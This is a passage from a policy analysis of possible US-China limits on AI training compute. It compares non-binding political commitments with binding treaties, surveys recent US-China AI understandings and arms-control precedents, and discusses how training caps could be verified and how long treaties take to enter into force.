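The president must also want the deal. Congress cannot negotiate with China. If it passed a joint resolution that the president opposed, it would need two thirds of both houses to override his veto, and he could still refuse to notify China that the United States accepted the agreement. A Democratic majority therefore cannot secure a cap against Trump's wishes. If Trump negotiated a cap and asked Congress to approve it, it would probably be much easier to find five or seven Republican senators to support their own party's president.

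## The case for starting with political commitments

Presidents Trump and Xi could announce the imagined cap on AI training at the end of a summit, without a vote in Congress, and order their armed forces and agencies to follow it the same day. A binding agreement could take years, and by then the leading models may be far more capable.

A political commitment is also easier to revise, which matters because more efficient training methods would weaken a fixed cap every year. Lowering the cap in a Senate-ratified treaty could require Senate approval again. The two leaders could lower a non-binding cap at their next meeting, and they meet often. AsiaOne reports that they plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in Miami in mid-December.

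Supporters also expect political commitments to lead to binding law. Two governments that have observed a limit for a few years know how burdensome it is and how well they can check it, and a later treaty can record what they already do. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway give several examples in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). Ministerial declarations on the Baltic Sea in 1988 and 1992 led to a binding convention on its marine environment. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China set out principles for their relations, prepared the way for full diplomatic relations later that decade. Congress also passed a statute to carry out the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of world trade. The Kimberley Process is probably the most relevant example for AI, because it led to rules for private companies.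 But these are selected successes, so they don't show how often a political commitment leads to a binding one.

### The rise of non-binding agreements

The three law professors built the first databases of American non-binding agreements. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués that the White House and the State Department issued with foreign governments. The other holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, which look much like treaties and often have numbered articles and withdrawal clauses. Many of these were not public. The professors found substantial online collections at only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices they looked at, and filed 23 freedom of information requests for the rest. They also sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive.

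The number of formal non-binding agreements in the database grew gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. Binding executive agreements became rarer over the same period. President Clinton signed an average of 257 a year and President Obama 148. The State Department's published series lists 62 for 2022. By 2016, the last year that Bradley and colleagues could compare, the non-binding agreements they had found were beginning to outnumber the binding ones.

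Some of this growth may reflect gaps in the records, since agencies are less likely to have digitised their older agreements. But nearly all the officials Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies relied on non-binding agreements more than before, and most of the foreign experts they surveyed reported the same trend. The true total is also much higher. The Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that might fall under the request and had handed over only several hundred when the article went to press.

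Presidents have reason to prefer political commitments because they don't need the Senate's approval. When a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the Obama administration had not sent the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Some agencies said they chose non-binding agreements because they did not know whether they would have the money to keep a binding promise, and others said they wanted to get to know a foreign partner first. An antitrust official at the Justice Department called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said the department tended to use them with China, India and Russia.

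Most of the formal agreements cover routine cooperation. About 57% provide for regulatory cooperation, 53% for exchanging information and 20% for inspections. Bradley and colleagues think the non-binding form works well for such tasks because each side can stop cooperating if the other does, without losing a large investment. They think a binding agreement may be better when one side has to perform first. By that reasoning, a political commitment suits the reporting duty in the imagined AI deal better than it suits the cap. If China stopped reporting its training runs, the United States could stop too and lose little. But if American companies cancelled a large run and China then secretly completed one, the Americans could not recover the lost months.

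Bradley and colleagues worry most about secrecy. Most agencies kept no central file of their own non-binding agreements, and the State Department often did not know what other departments had promised. They also found that officials draft these documents carelessly. The State Department advises negotiators to avoid words such as "shall" and "agree", which suggest a legal obligation, yet 45% of the formal agreements contain "shall". The two sides can then disagree about whether an agreement is binding. For example, the United States considered a 2019 agreement on migration with Mexico binding, while Mexico did not.

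A rival may also refuse a non-binding promise because it is too weak. In the talks that led to the Treaty of Moscow, President George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. President Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The best precedent for a fast political commitment between rivals is a pair of announcements from 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in Moscow that August, and American officials feared that nobody would reliably control its thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield.

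On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American steps conditional on its answer. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

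Historians call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The two leaders signed no agreement and asked no legislature for approval. By May 1992 Russia had moved the Soviet tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics back to its own territory, and in early July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. The American weapons due for destruction included about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles. Destroying them took much longer than withdrawing them, and the United States did not dismantle its last nuclear artillery shell until 2003.

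The initiatives did not provide for inspections or an agreed count of each side's warheads. The United States could see that Soviet ships and units no longer had certain weapons, but could not establish how many warheads Russia had destroyed and how many it had moved into storage. In 2004, more than a decade after the announcements, a senior State Department official said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, and the two governments still had no agreed way to settle the question.

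This is strong evidence that rivals can act within weeks and without a treaty, but weaker evidence that they would give up something they value. Nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose once the Warsaw Pact collapsed, and both leaders wanted the Soviet weapons under secure control. Neither the US nor China sees frontier AI as obsolete. Bush and Gorbachev were also giving orders to their own armed forces. Trump could give the Pentagon a similar order, but it would not cover the private companies that train the leading American models. AI limits would also need verification more, because one secret training run could decide which country led, whereas a warhead hidden in storage in 1992 added little to Russia's arsenal.

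### US-Chinese understandings on AI

The United States and China have reached three publicly announced understandings on AI since 2024, all at meetings between their presidents. Presidents Biden and Xi reached the first in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not issue a joint text, but the White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each published an account of the meeting that included this point in similar words. This was a new public position for China. The United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, so the promise required no change in US policy.

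Governments had also issued separate accounts of a deal before. Bradley and colleagues describe a 2015 cybersecurity deal that Obama announced in a White House fact sheet and China announced in its own summary of Xi's visit. Eight years later, neither government had disclosed the underlying agreement.

The second understanding came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and again each government issued its own statement. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical, but it refers to "super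 intelligence" where the Chinese list says AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term. The next exchange would take place "in" November according to China and "by" November according to the United States.

The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording, even though the two governments published it separately. That makes this the best documented of the three understandings, but it still has very little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a somewhat broader result. He said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances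 strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither government's published item on the AI dialogue contains that promise.

The third understanding, from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, is the least clear. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different promises, because using a drone that chose its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second.

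The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not clearly support either version. Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's own appeal, and the passage does not mention military decisions. By contrast, it says that the two sides agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". China may accept Bessent's account but have chosen not to publicise it, or it may think that the leaders only expressed similar views.

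There appears to be no joint text that would settle the matter. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### What Congress must receive

The Case-Zablocki Act now covers some non-binding instruments, but it does not guarantee that Congress sees a text. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. A senior senator used the second route in April 2025 to request the arrangements for detaining deportees in El Salvador, and the secretary of state then submitted the diplomatic notes.

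A political commitment to the imagined training cap would almost certainly qualify as significant. The State Department considers, among other things, whether an instrument matters to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or needs changes to US law. The department would also have to name the legal authority for the commitment, but this requirement has produced little information so far. The Congressional Research Service found that for every non-binding instrument reported up to July 2026, including a June memorandum with Iran, the department had given the same general statement about the president's power to represent the country.

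The law also appears to have a gap for non-binding oral commitments. It requires binding oral agreements to be put into writing but has no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones, and the State Department's regulations do not seem to mention them. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might conclude that Congress left them out on purpose. If Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen understanding only in conversation, the State Department may have no duty to write it down. Even a written version could fall under the exemption for instruments that rest on the Defense Department's authority.

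The courts might not help. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed the publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, to pursue a suit over late and missing publications under the act. A victory could force the State Department to publish documents it has, but not to create a record of a conversation.

### Proposals for a fuller agreement

The seventeen Democrats who wrote to Trump in September want the talks to go further. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026), they wanted the two governments to discuss, besides common standards for testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification" of any agreement. The press release describes this as a call for a "formal agreement", which could mean any of the legal forms.

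The letter's most important demand is for verification, because none of the three understandings includes it. A dialogue can work without inspections, but outsiders cannot easily check compliance with a rule that humans must take part in major military decisions, since a weapon may look the same whether or not a person approved its target.

Britain has proposed a wider political commitment. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 leaders normally publish their conclusions as non-binding statements that every member accepts, so the compact would probably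 take that form. It would also need the consent of Trump, who at the Shenzhen summit opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### The missing limit on building AI

None of the three understandings limits what anyone may build. Under all of them, an American or Chinese developer could start a training run of any size tomorrow without telling the other government. The Manchester Compact might require disclosure, but its announced themes do not include a cap. Washington is trying to restrict Chinese AI without China's agreement. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips.

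Governments can agree to real limits through non-binding commitments. Bush and Gorbachev used them to remove whole classes of weapons. The Obama administration used one for its emissions target under the Paris Agreement, then carried out the target with regulations under existing statutes. The more likely obstacle to limiting AI development is that the two governments do not yet want to, and in that case a binding agreement would fail for the same reason.

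The form could still matter if a government distrusts its rival. It might refuse a non-binding cap but accept a binding and verified one, as Putin preferred a treaty to Bush's informal offer. If distrust is the main obstacle, starting with the weakest form could waste time. It could also let both leaders claim progress on AI safety while their developers carried on as before.

The sequence so far only slightly supports the idea that early promises lead to stronger ones. Between 2024 and 2026 the subject widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but the newest promise has the least agreed wording. Stronger evidence would be an agreement on which AI incidents each government must report, followed by advance notice of training runs above a stated size. Notice would not restrict anyone, but it would require both governments to find out what their own developers were doing,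 which they would need to know to enforce a cap.

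## The case that no legal form will bind rivals in time

Some critics think it hardly matters whether AI limits take the form of a treaty, an executive agreement or a joint statement, because the United States and China would not comply with any of them. They argue that neither government could reliably detect the other's violations, and that a country that complied would fall behind one that cheated. They also argue that the leaders do not want limits anyway, and that no document restrains a great power that thinks its survival or primacy is at stake.

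Only the last premise is mainly about law. The first two would weaken any kind of agreement, and the third is enough to prevent one as long as it remains true.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before one of the 2026 summits. The paper supports talks without a formal agreement, including regular discussions, voluntary norms and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It opposes any enforceable limit on American AI companies and warns that talks can drift towards binding promises, especially when finance officials such as Bessent lead them and want results to announce at a summit.

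The argument rests on two historical examples. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The limits held for about a decade, until Japan left and built ships without restriction. By then the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and how little countries stood to lose by breaking the agreements.

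That explanation fits the biological case much better than the naval one. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan openly gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years' warning. The treaty was also not the only constraint on the US Navy. In 1934 Congress was still authorising ships to bring the fleet up to its treaty limits.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a more serious warning, because it had no inspections and the Soviet programme ran until the early 1990s. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so it did not give up its programme in exchange for a false Soviet promise. The Senate's consent to the convention did not make Soviet cheating easier to detect.

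### Counting chips

R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage because no count of a model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) tracks its capability. This is a good objection to a limit on parameters, but the imagined cap limits arithmetic operations, and performing a very large number of those requires a very large number of chips.

A training run of 10^27 operations would occupy roughly 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw something like 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the site would still be very large.

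Governments have several ways to look for such a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts about construction, and inspections of suspect buildings. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its design documents to look for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities.

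Detection gets harder as training methods improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 after five years. By the end of the imagined deal, a government could train an equally capable model in 100 days with about 1,200 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips may need monitoring. A government could also split a run between several sites that each look innocent, or claim that chips training a new model were only running an old one for users. Slower connections between chips might prevent large training runs while still letting people use finished models, but this approach also has many drawbacks.

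Some critics argue that governments could train AI models on ordinary processors spread over tens of thousands of servers. This would be harder to detect than uranium enrichment, which needs specialised plants with recognisable signatures, because one small server cluster looks like any other. The usual reply is that training would take far more of these slower processors. If a secret run needed even 1% of the world's supply, somebody would probably notice the purchases.

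New hardware might help governments verify limits on AI training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would keep verifiable records of what they did, so a developer could prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. Governments could start with informal checks of particular claims and formalize them in an agreement later. They could also check that every published model matched a recorded run, but this would not catch a model that a government trained on other chips and kept secret.

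The verification objection is therefore weak against a high cap in its first year or two, but much stronger against a limit on the same level of capability five years later. Inspections do not require a particular legal form, since some non-binding agreements already provide for them.

### What the complying country would lose

R Street also worries that other countries would use any American restraint to catch up or overtake. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, published in September 2026 by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the opposite fear from Chinese experts, who believe that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who want to race both aim to contain China.

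Both complaints have some basis. Under a common cap, the leading country has to stop first, and its rival can then catch up but cannot overtake it by training a larger model. Each side could call this unfair, as Senator Jackson did with the missile numbers in SALT I, and still prefer the cap to an unrestricted race.

The objection that countries will cheat is harder to answer. Neither superpower expected to escape retaliation in a nuclear war, but critics of an AI treaty argue that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to prevent retaliation altogether. If leaders believe this, even a small chance of success could justify a secret training run.

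If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other to suspend or end the treaty. A country that discovered such a violation could therefore stop complying, and would lose only the time since the violation began. But if the violation were a 100-day training run, discovery in the third month might come too late.

Some critics conclude that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because the most cautious developers would stop while authoritarian governments continued in secret. Whether they are right depends on how the risks compare. If a treaty raised the chance of a disaster under an authoritarian government by one percentage point and reduced the chance of losing control of AI by five, many people would accept it.

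Rival states have accepted limits on weapons they valued, not only on obsolete ones. After 1922 the United States and Britain scrapped battleships and cancelled others under construction. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, including modern types deployed within the previous dozen years, and let each other's inspectors watch. These cases are less reassuring about AI because AI models, unlike missiles, can earn money. Under a training cap, both governments would forgo economic growth as well as military power.

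### Trump's opposition to global rules

The premise that leaders do not want limits has the most direct evidence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported President Trump's answer in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*: whoever wins with AI wins.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he has long called a hoax. But he also said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l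 regulation on AI* (2026).

Four days after the speech rejecting a global regulator, Trump also spoke against working with China. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He had just finished the Washington summit, where the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

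Trump repeated his opposition on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but reports differ on one word. *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, and *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also uses "globalist". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relied on the White House press pool, has "robust regulation". The first wording leaves room for a deal between two countries, while the second seems to exclude any strict limit. In every account Trump also accepted that AI had some dangers or harmful elements, or opposed efforts to "stifle" it, and none suggests that he wants a cap.

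China's account of the summit is slightly more encouraging. According to EconoTimes, the foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no agreed safety mechanism. Xi has asked for shared rules and human control more consistently than Trump has, but he has not publicly offered to stop Chinese developers from building models above a particular size.

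Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a deal within the next two years would need him to change his mind, whatever its legal form. A major incident is probably the most likely reason he would.

### Starting before the terms are clear

Sceptics sometimes add that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain. Negotiators would have to decide which chips to track, how to measure dangerous capabilities, and what to do about models that already exceed the limit. This objection is weaker than the others because, as Manheim replies, talks can begin without exact rules. In trade negotiations, for example, each side arrives with industries it wants to protect and learns only during the talks what the other will concede.

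Nuclear negotiators also made more progress once they stopped trying to settle everything at once. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union answered with a plan to prohibit the weapons first. Both governments said they wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they could not agree on how, and neither plan succeeded. Later agreements dealt with one part of the problem at a time, beginning with nuclear tests in 1963 and the spread of weapons in 1968.

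Vague terms matter more when the parties also disagree about the purpose. In 2021 World Health Organization members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Some mainly wanted fairer access to vaccines, and others wanted stronger health systems or more reliable supply chains. The agreement they adopted in 2025 touches on many of these subjects but leaves each government in charge of its own health policy.

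The missing details are a reason to begin technical talks on AI early. Officials could compare methods for counting chips before either president accepted a cap, and the work would be ready if a crisis changed the presidents' minds. But the talks could not create a shared purpose, which Trump's statements currently rule out.

### Law and national survival

In April 2026 Yudkowsky, whose book with Soares accompanied MIRI's first draft treaty, argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that companies and individual countries could not stop superintelligence on their own. He wanted a global treaty to restrict the specialised chips used to train and run frontier models.

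Critics argue that international law does little to bind powerful states when their interests diverge. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The critics doubt that anyone would believe a threat to bomb a Chinese data centre when the United States and its allies would not fight Russia over Ukraine.

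North Korea is a better case for treaties than it first appears. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a weapon until 2006, and 21 years would be a very long delay for AI. The treaty does not explain the whole delay, because bombs are difficult to build and a 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Washington did not consider that deal legally binding. So an agreement may slow even a determined government, whether or not it is a treaty.

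The Ukrainian example gives even less reason to hope that a stronger legal form would help. The legal status of the Budapest Memorandum is disputed, but Russia's invasion also violated the UN Charter, which is binding. The following year, Russia suspended New START, a ratified arms treaty. Supporters of an AI treaty can point out that many countries sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, even though few governments saw the war as a threat to their own existence. Governments might respond more forcefully to an AI project they thought could kill everyone.

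If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* takes this argument further by arguing that if governments understood that superintelligence would destroy its builders too, most would have little reason to break a ban, and an alliance of major powers could deter the rest. But leaders act on the danger they perceive, and a government that expects to control superintelligence would still have a reason to build it. Many governments did little about climate change even as evidence accumulated for decades. Convincing evidence about superintelligence might arrive only after somebody had built it.

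Legal form matters most between these extremes, when a government has accepted a limit and is later tempted to abandon it. A binding agreement with a notice period would require that government to announce its withdrawal or break the law, and either choice would give opponents at home and abroad something specific to object to. But a leader who believed that the country's survival depended on the next training run would probably go ahead anyway.

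## How long arms control treaties take to enter into force

Even if the United States and China both wanted a binding limit on AI, they would need time to negotiate a text and more time to bring it into force. Past arms control treaties give a rough idea of how long each step might take. A different legal form could shorten the wait between signature and entry into force, but it would probably do little to shorten the negotiations.

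### Twelve agreements

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) and the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. The last two columns are in months.

| Agreement | Subject | Talks began | Signed | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | May 1955 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 99 | 2 |
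| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | – | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | – | 20 |
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | – | 1974 | 1990 | – | about 190 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | Autumn 1980 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 86 | 6 |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | about 108 | 40 |
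| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | May 1989 | 24 March 1992 | 1 Jan 2002 | 34 | 117 |
| START II | Long-range nuclear weapons | June 1992 | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | 7 | Never |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | – | 13 Jan 1993 | April 1997 | – | 51 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | – | Sept 1996 | Not yet | – | Not yet |
| SORT (Treaty of Moscow) | Deployed nuclear warheads | Nov 2001 | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 6 | 12 |
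| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | April 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 12 | 10 |

Eight of the agreements have a start date. Their negotiating times were 6, 7, 12, 30, 34, 86, 99 and 108 months, with a median of 32 months. The median depends heavily on what counts as the start. The Limited Test Ban is measured from the first attempt in 1955. If it were measured from the final round of talks in July 1963, the median would fall to 21 months. Open Skies is measured from when President George H. W. Bush revived an idea that President Eisenhower had proposed in 1955.

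The second median counts the two agreements that never entered into force as the longest delays, because leaving them out would make ratification look faster than it is. The exact length of these delays does not affect the median, so they go at the end of the list, after the Threshold Test Ban at 190 months. The middle two of the twelve agreements are then the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 20 months and START I at 40, which gives a median of 30 months. Without the two failures, the middle values would be 12 and 20 months, and the median would be 16.

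Two countries can usually bring a treaty into force sooner than a large group can. Seven of the twelve treaties began as agreements between Washington and Moscow, and their median time from signature to entry into force is 12 months, even counting START II, which never entered into force. Of the six with a start date for talks, three entered into force within three years of that date: SORT (about 18 months), New START (22 months) and the ABM Treaty (34 months). A Senate-ratified treaty between the United States and China could therefore enter into force within a few years, but it would have to be one of the faster ones.

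### Time spent negotiating

The length of the talks depended largely on whether both governments wanted a deal. In the INF talks, the Reagan administration first proposed eliminating the missiles, which most observers thought would not appeal to the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. The walkout also interrupted the START I talks, and the INF talks did not resume until January 1985. In June 1987, under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union proposed a global ban much like the original American one, and the two governments signed the treaty six months later.

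SORT took only six months to negotiate, partly because it contained so little. It had no inspections, and its single limit applied to "strategic nuclear warheads", which it did not define. The treaty was legally binding, as President Putin had wanted, so binding agreements can be negotiated quickly.

New START took a year to negotiate, even though the United States and Russia both wanted it and could copy from START I. They needed to finish before START I expired on 5 December 2009, but they signed the new treaty four months late, and neither treaty was in force for 14 months. The two countries had been discussing a replacement since 2006, but the Bush administration did not at first want a new treaty. Negotiators working on an AI cap would have no earlier treaty to copy.

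The twelve agreements also leave out talks that never produced a text. The United States first proposed a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for nuclear weapons more than 50 years ago. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a mandate for such a treaty. But the conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the negotiations. A median that includes only signed agreements makes arms control look faster than it is.

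### Why the Limited Test Ban was fast

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, and it entered into force 66 days after they signed it. They had already spent eight years in unsuccessful talks, disagreeing especially about verification.

The three governments finally agreed by leaving out underground tests. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet leadership. The earlier talks had helped by clarifying each government's position and reducing the disagreements, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

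The public also wanted an agreement. In 1954, fallout from an American test of about 15 megatons at Bikini atoll in the Pacific had given radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and to people on another atoll. Even so, the Senate held extensive hearings and debated the treaty for almost three weeks before consenting by 80 votes to 19. The treaty could then enter into force as soon as the three original parties had ratified it.

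The three countries accepted a much weaker treaty in exchange for this speed. They could continue testing underground, and France and China did not sign. A similar AI agreement might limit only what each government can see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leave out research and smaller sites. The United States and China could probably agree on that much sooner than on MIRI's fifteen articles, but developers could keep improving their models in the data centres they already had.

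### What delays ratification

Senate politics can delay a treaty, as happened with the Threshold Test Ban, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. In 1977 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was ready to send it to the full Senate, but held it back, partly to keep it from going ahead of the Panama Canal treaties on the calendar. Many senators also wanted better verification, and the Senate approved the treaty only after the two governments had added a verification protocol in 1990.

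The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. By April 2023, 177 states had ratified, including 36 of the 44, though Russia revoked its ratification later that year. Of the other eight, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty's organisation already runs most of its planned monitoring stations, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

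Requiring certain countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect makes sense when the absence of one could defeat the treaty's purpose. An AI cap would be of little use if either the United States or China stayed out. But each additional country on the list would gain a veto over the start date, so it might be better to let the cap begin when those two ratify and allow others to join later.

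START I was delayed because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus with about 30% of the strategic nuclear weapons that the treaty covered. In May 1992 these three states and Russia signed a protocol that made them all parties. The Russian parliament approved the treaty that November, but said Russia would not complete ratification until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament wanted compensation and security assurances first, and did not give final approval to joining until November 1994. START I entered into force less than three weeks later.

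START II failed because the Russian parliament linked it to other disputes. The US Senate took three years to approve it, partly because of an argument about the future of the American arms control agency. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, took even longer. Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* records that the Duma postponed one vote in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another in April 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. There was also opposition to the treaty itself. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the Communists and their allies, who controlled the Duma, opposed concessions to the West.

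In 1997 the United States and Russia signed a protocol to move START II's main deadline from January 2003 to the end of 2007, but the protocol also needed approval. The Duma approved START II in April 2000, on condition that the United States ratified the protocol and several agreements about the ABM Treaty. President Clinton never sent the ABM agreements to the Senate because he feared defeat. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

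An AI treaty would face both dangers. Either country could delay it over a dispute about Taiwan or chip exports, and its limits could become outdated during the wait. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall to about a sixteenth of its starting level in 30 months.

Congress can also delay a treaty after the Senate consents to it. In September 2008 the Senate approved an amendment to a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but the United States could not ratify it until Congress passed a law to carry it out, in June 2015. The House had passed versions of this law in two earlier Congresses, but the Senate had not acted on them. An AI treaty that needed a statute could face a similar delay. Hathaway's single act of approval and implementation would avoid it.

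Some limits also start long after a treaty enters into force. The INF Treaty gave the two countries three years to destroy their missiles, and New START gave them seven years to make their reductions. SORT's only limit was to apply on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The Limited Test Ban applied as soon as it entered into force, because countries only had to stop certain nuclear tests. An AI cap could work the same way if it covered only new training runs.

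### What a different form would save

An executive agreement would avoid the wait for the Senate's consent to a treaty. For the eight agreements with a start date, the median wait from signature to Senate consent was about nine months, compared with 32 months for the talks. The middle two waits were 258 days for New START and 286 days for SORT.

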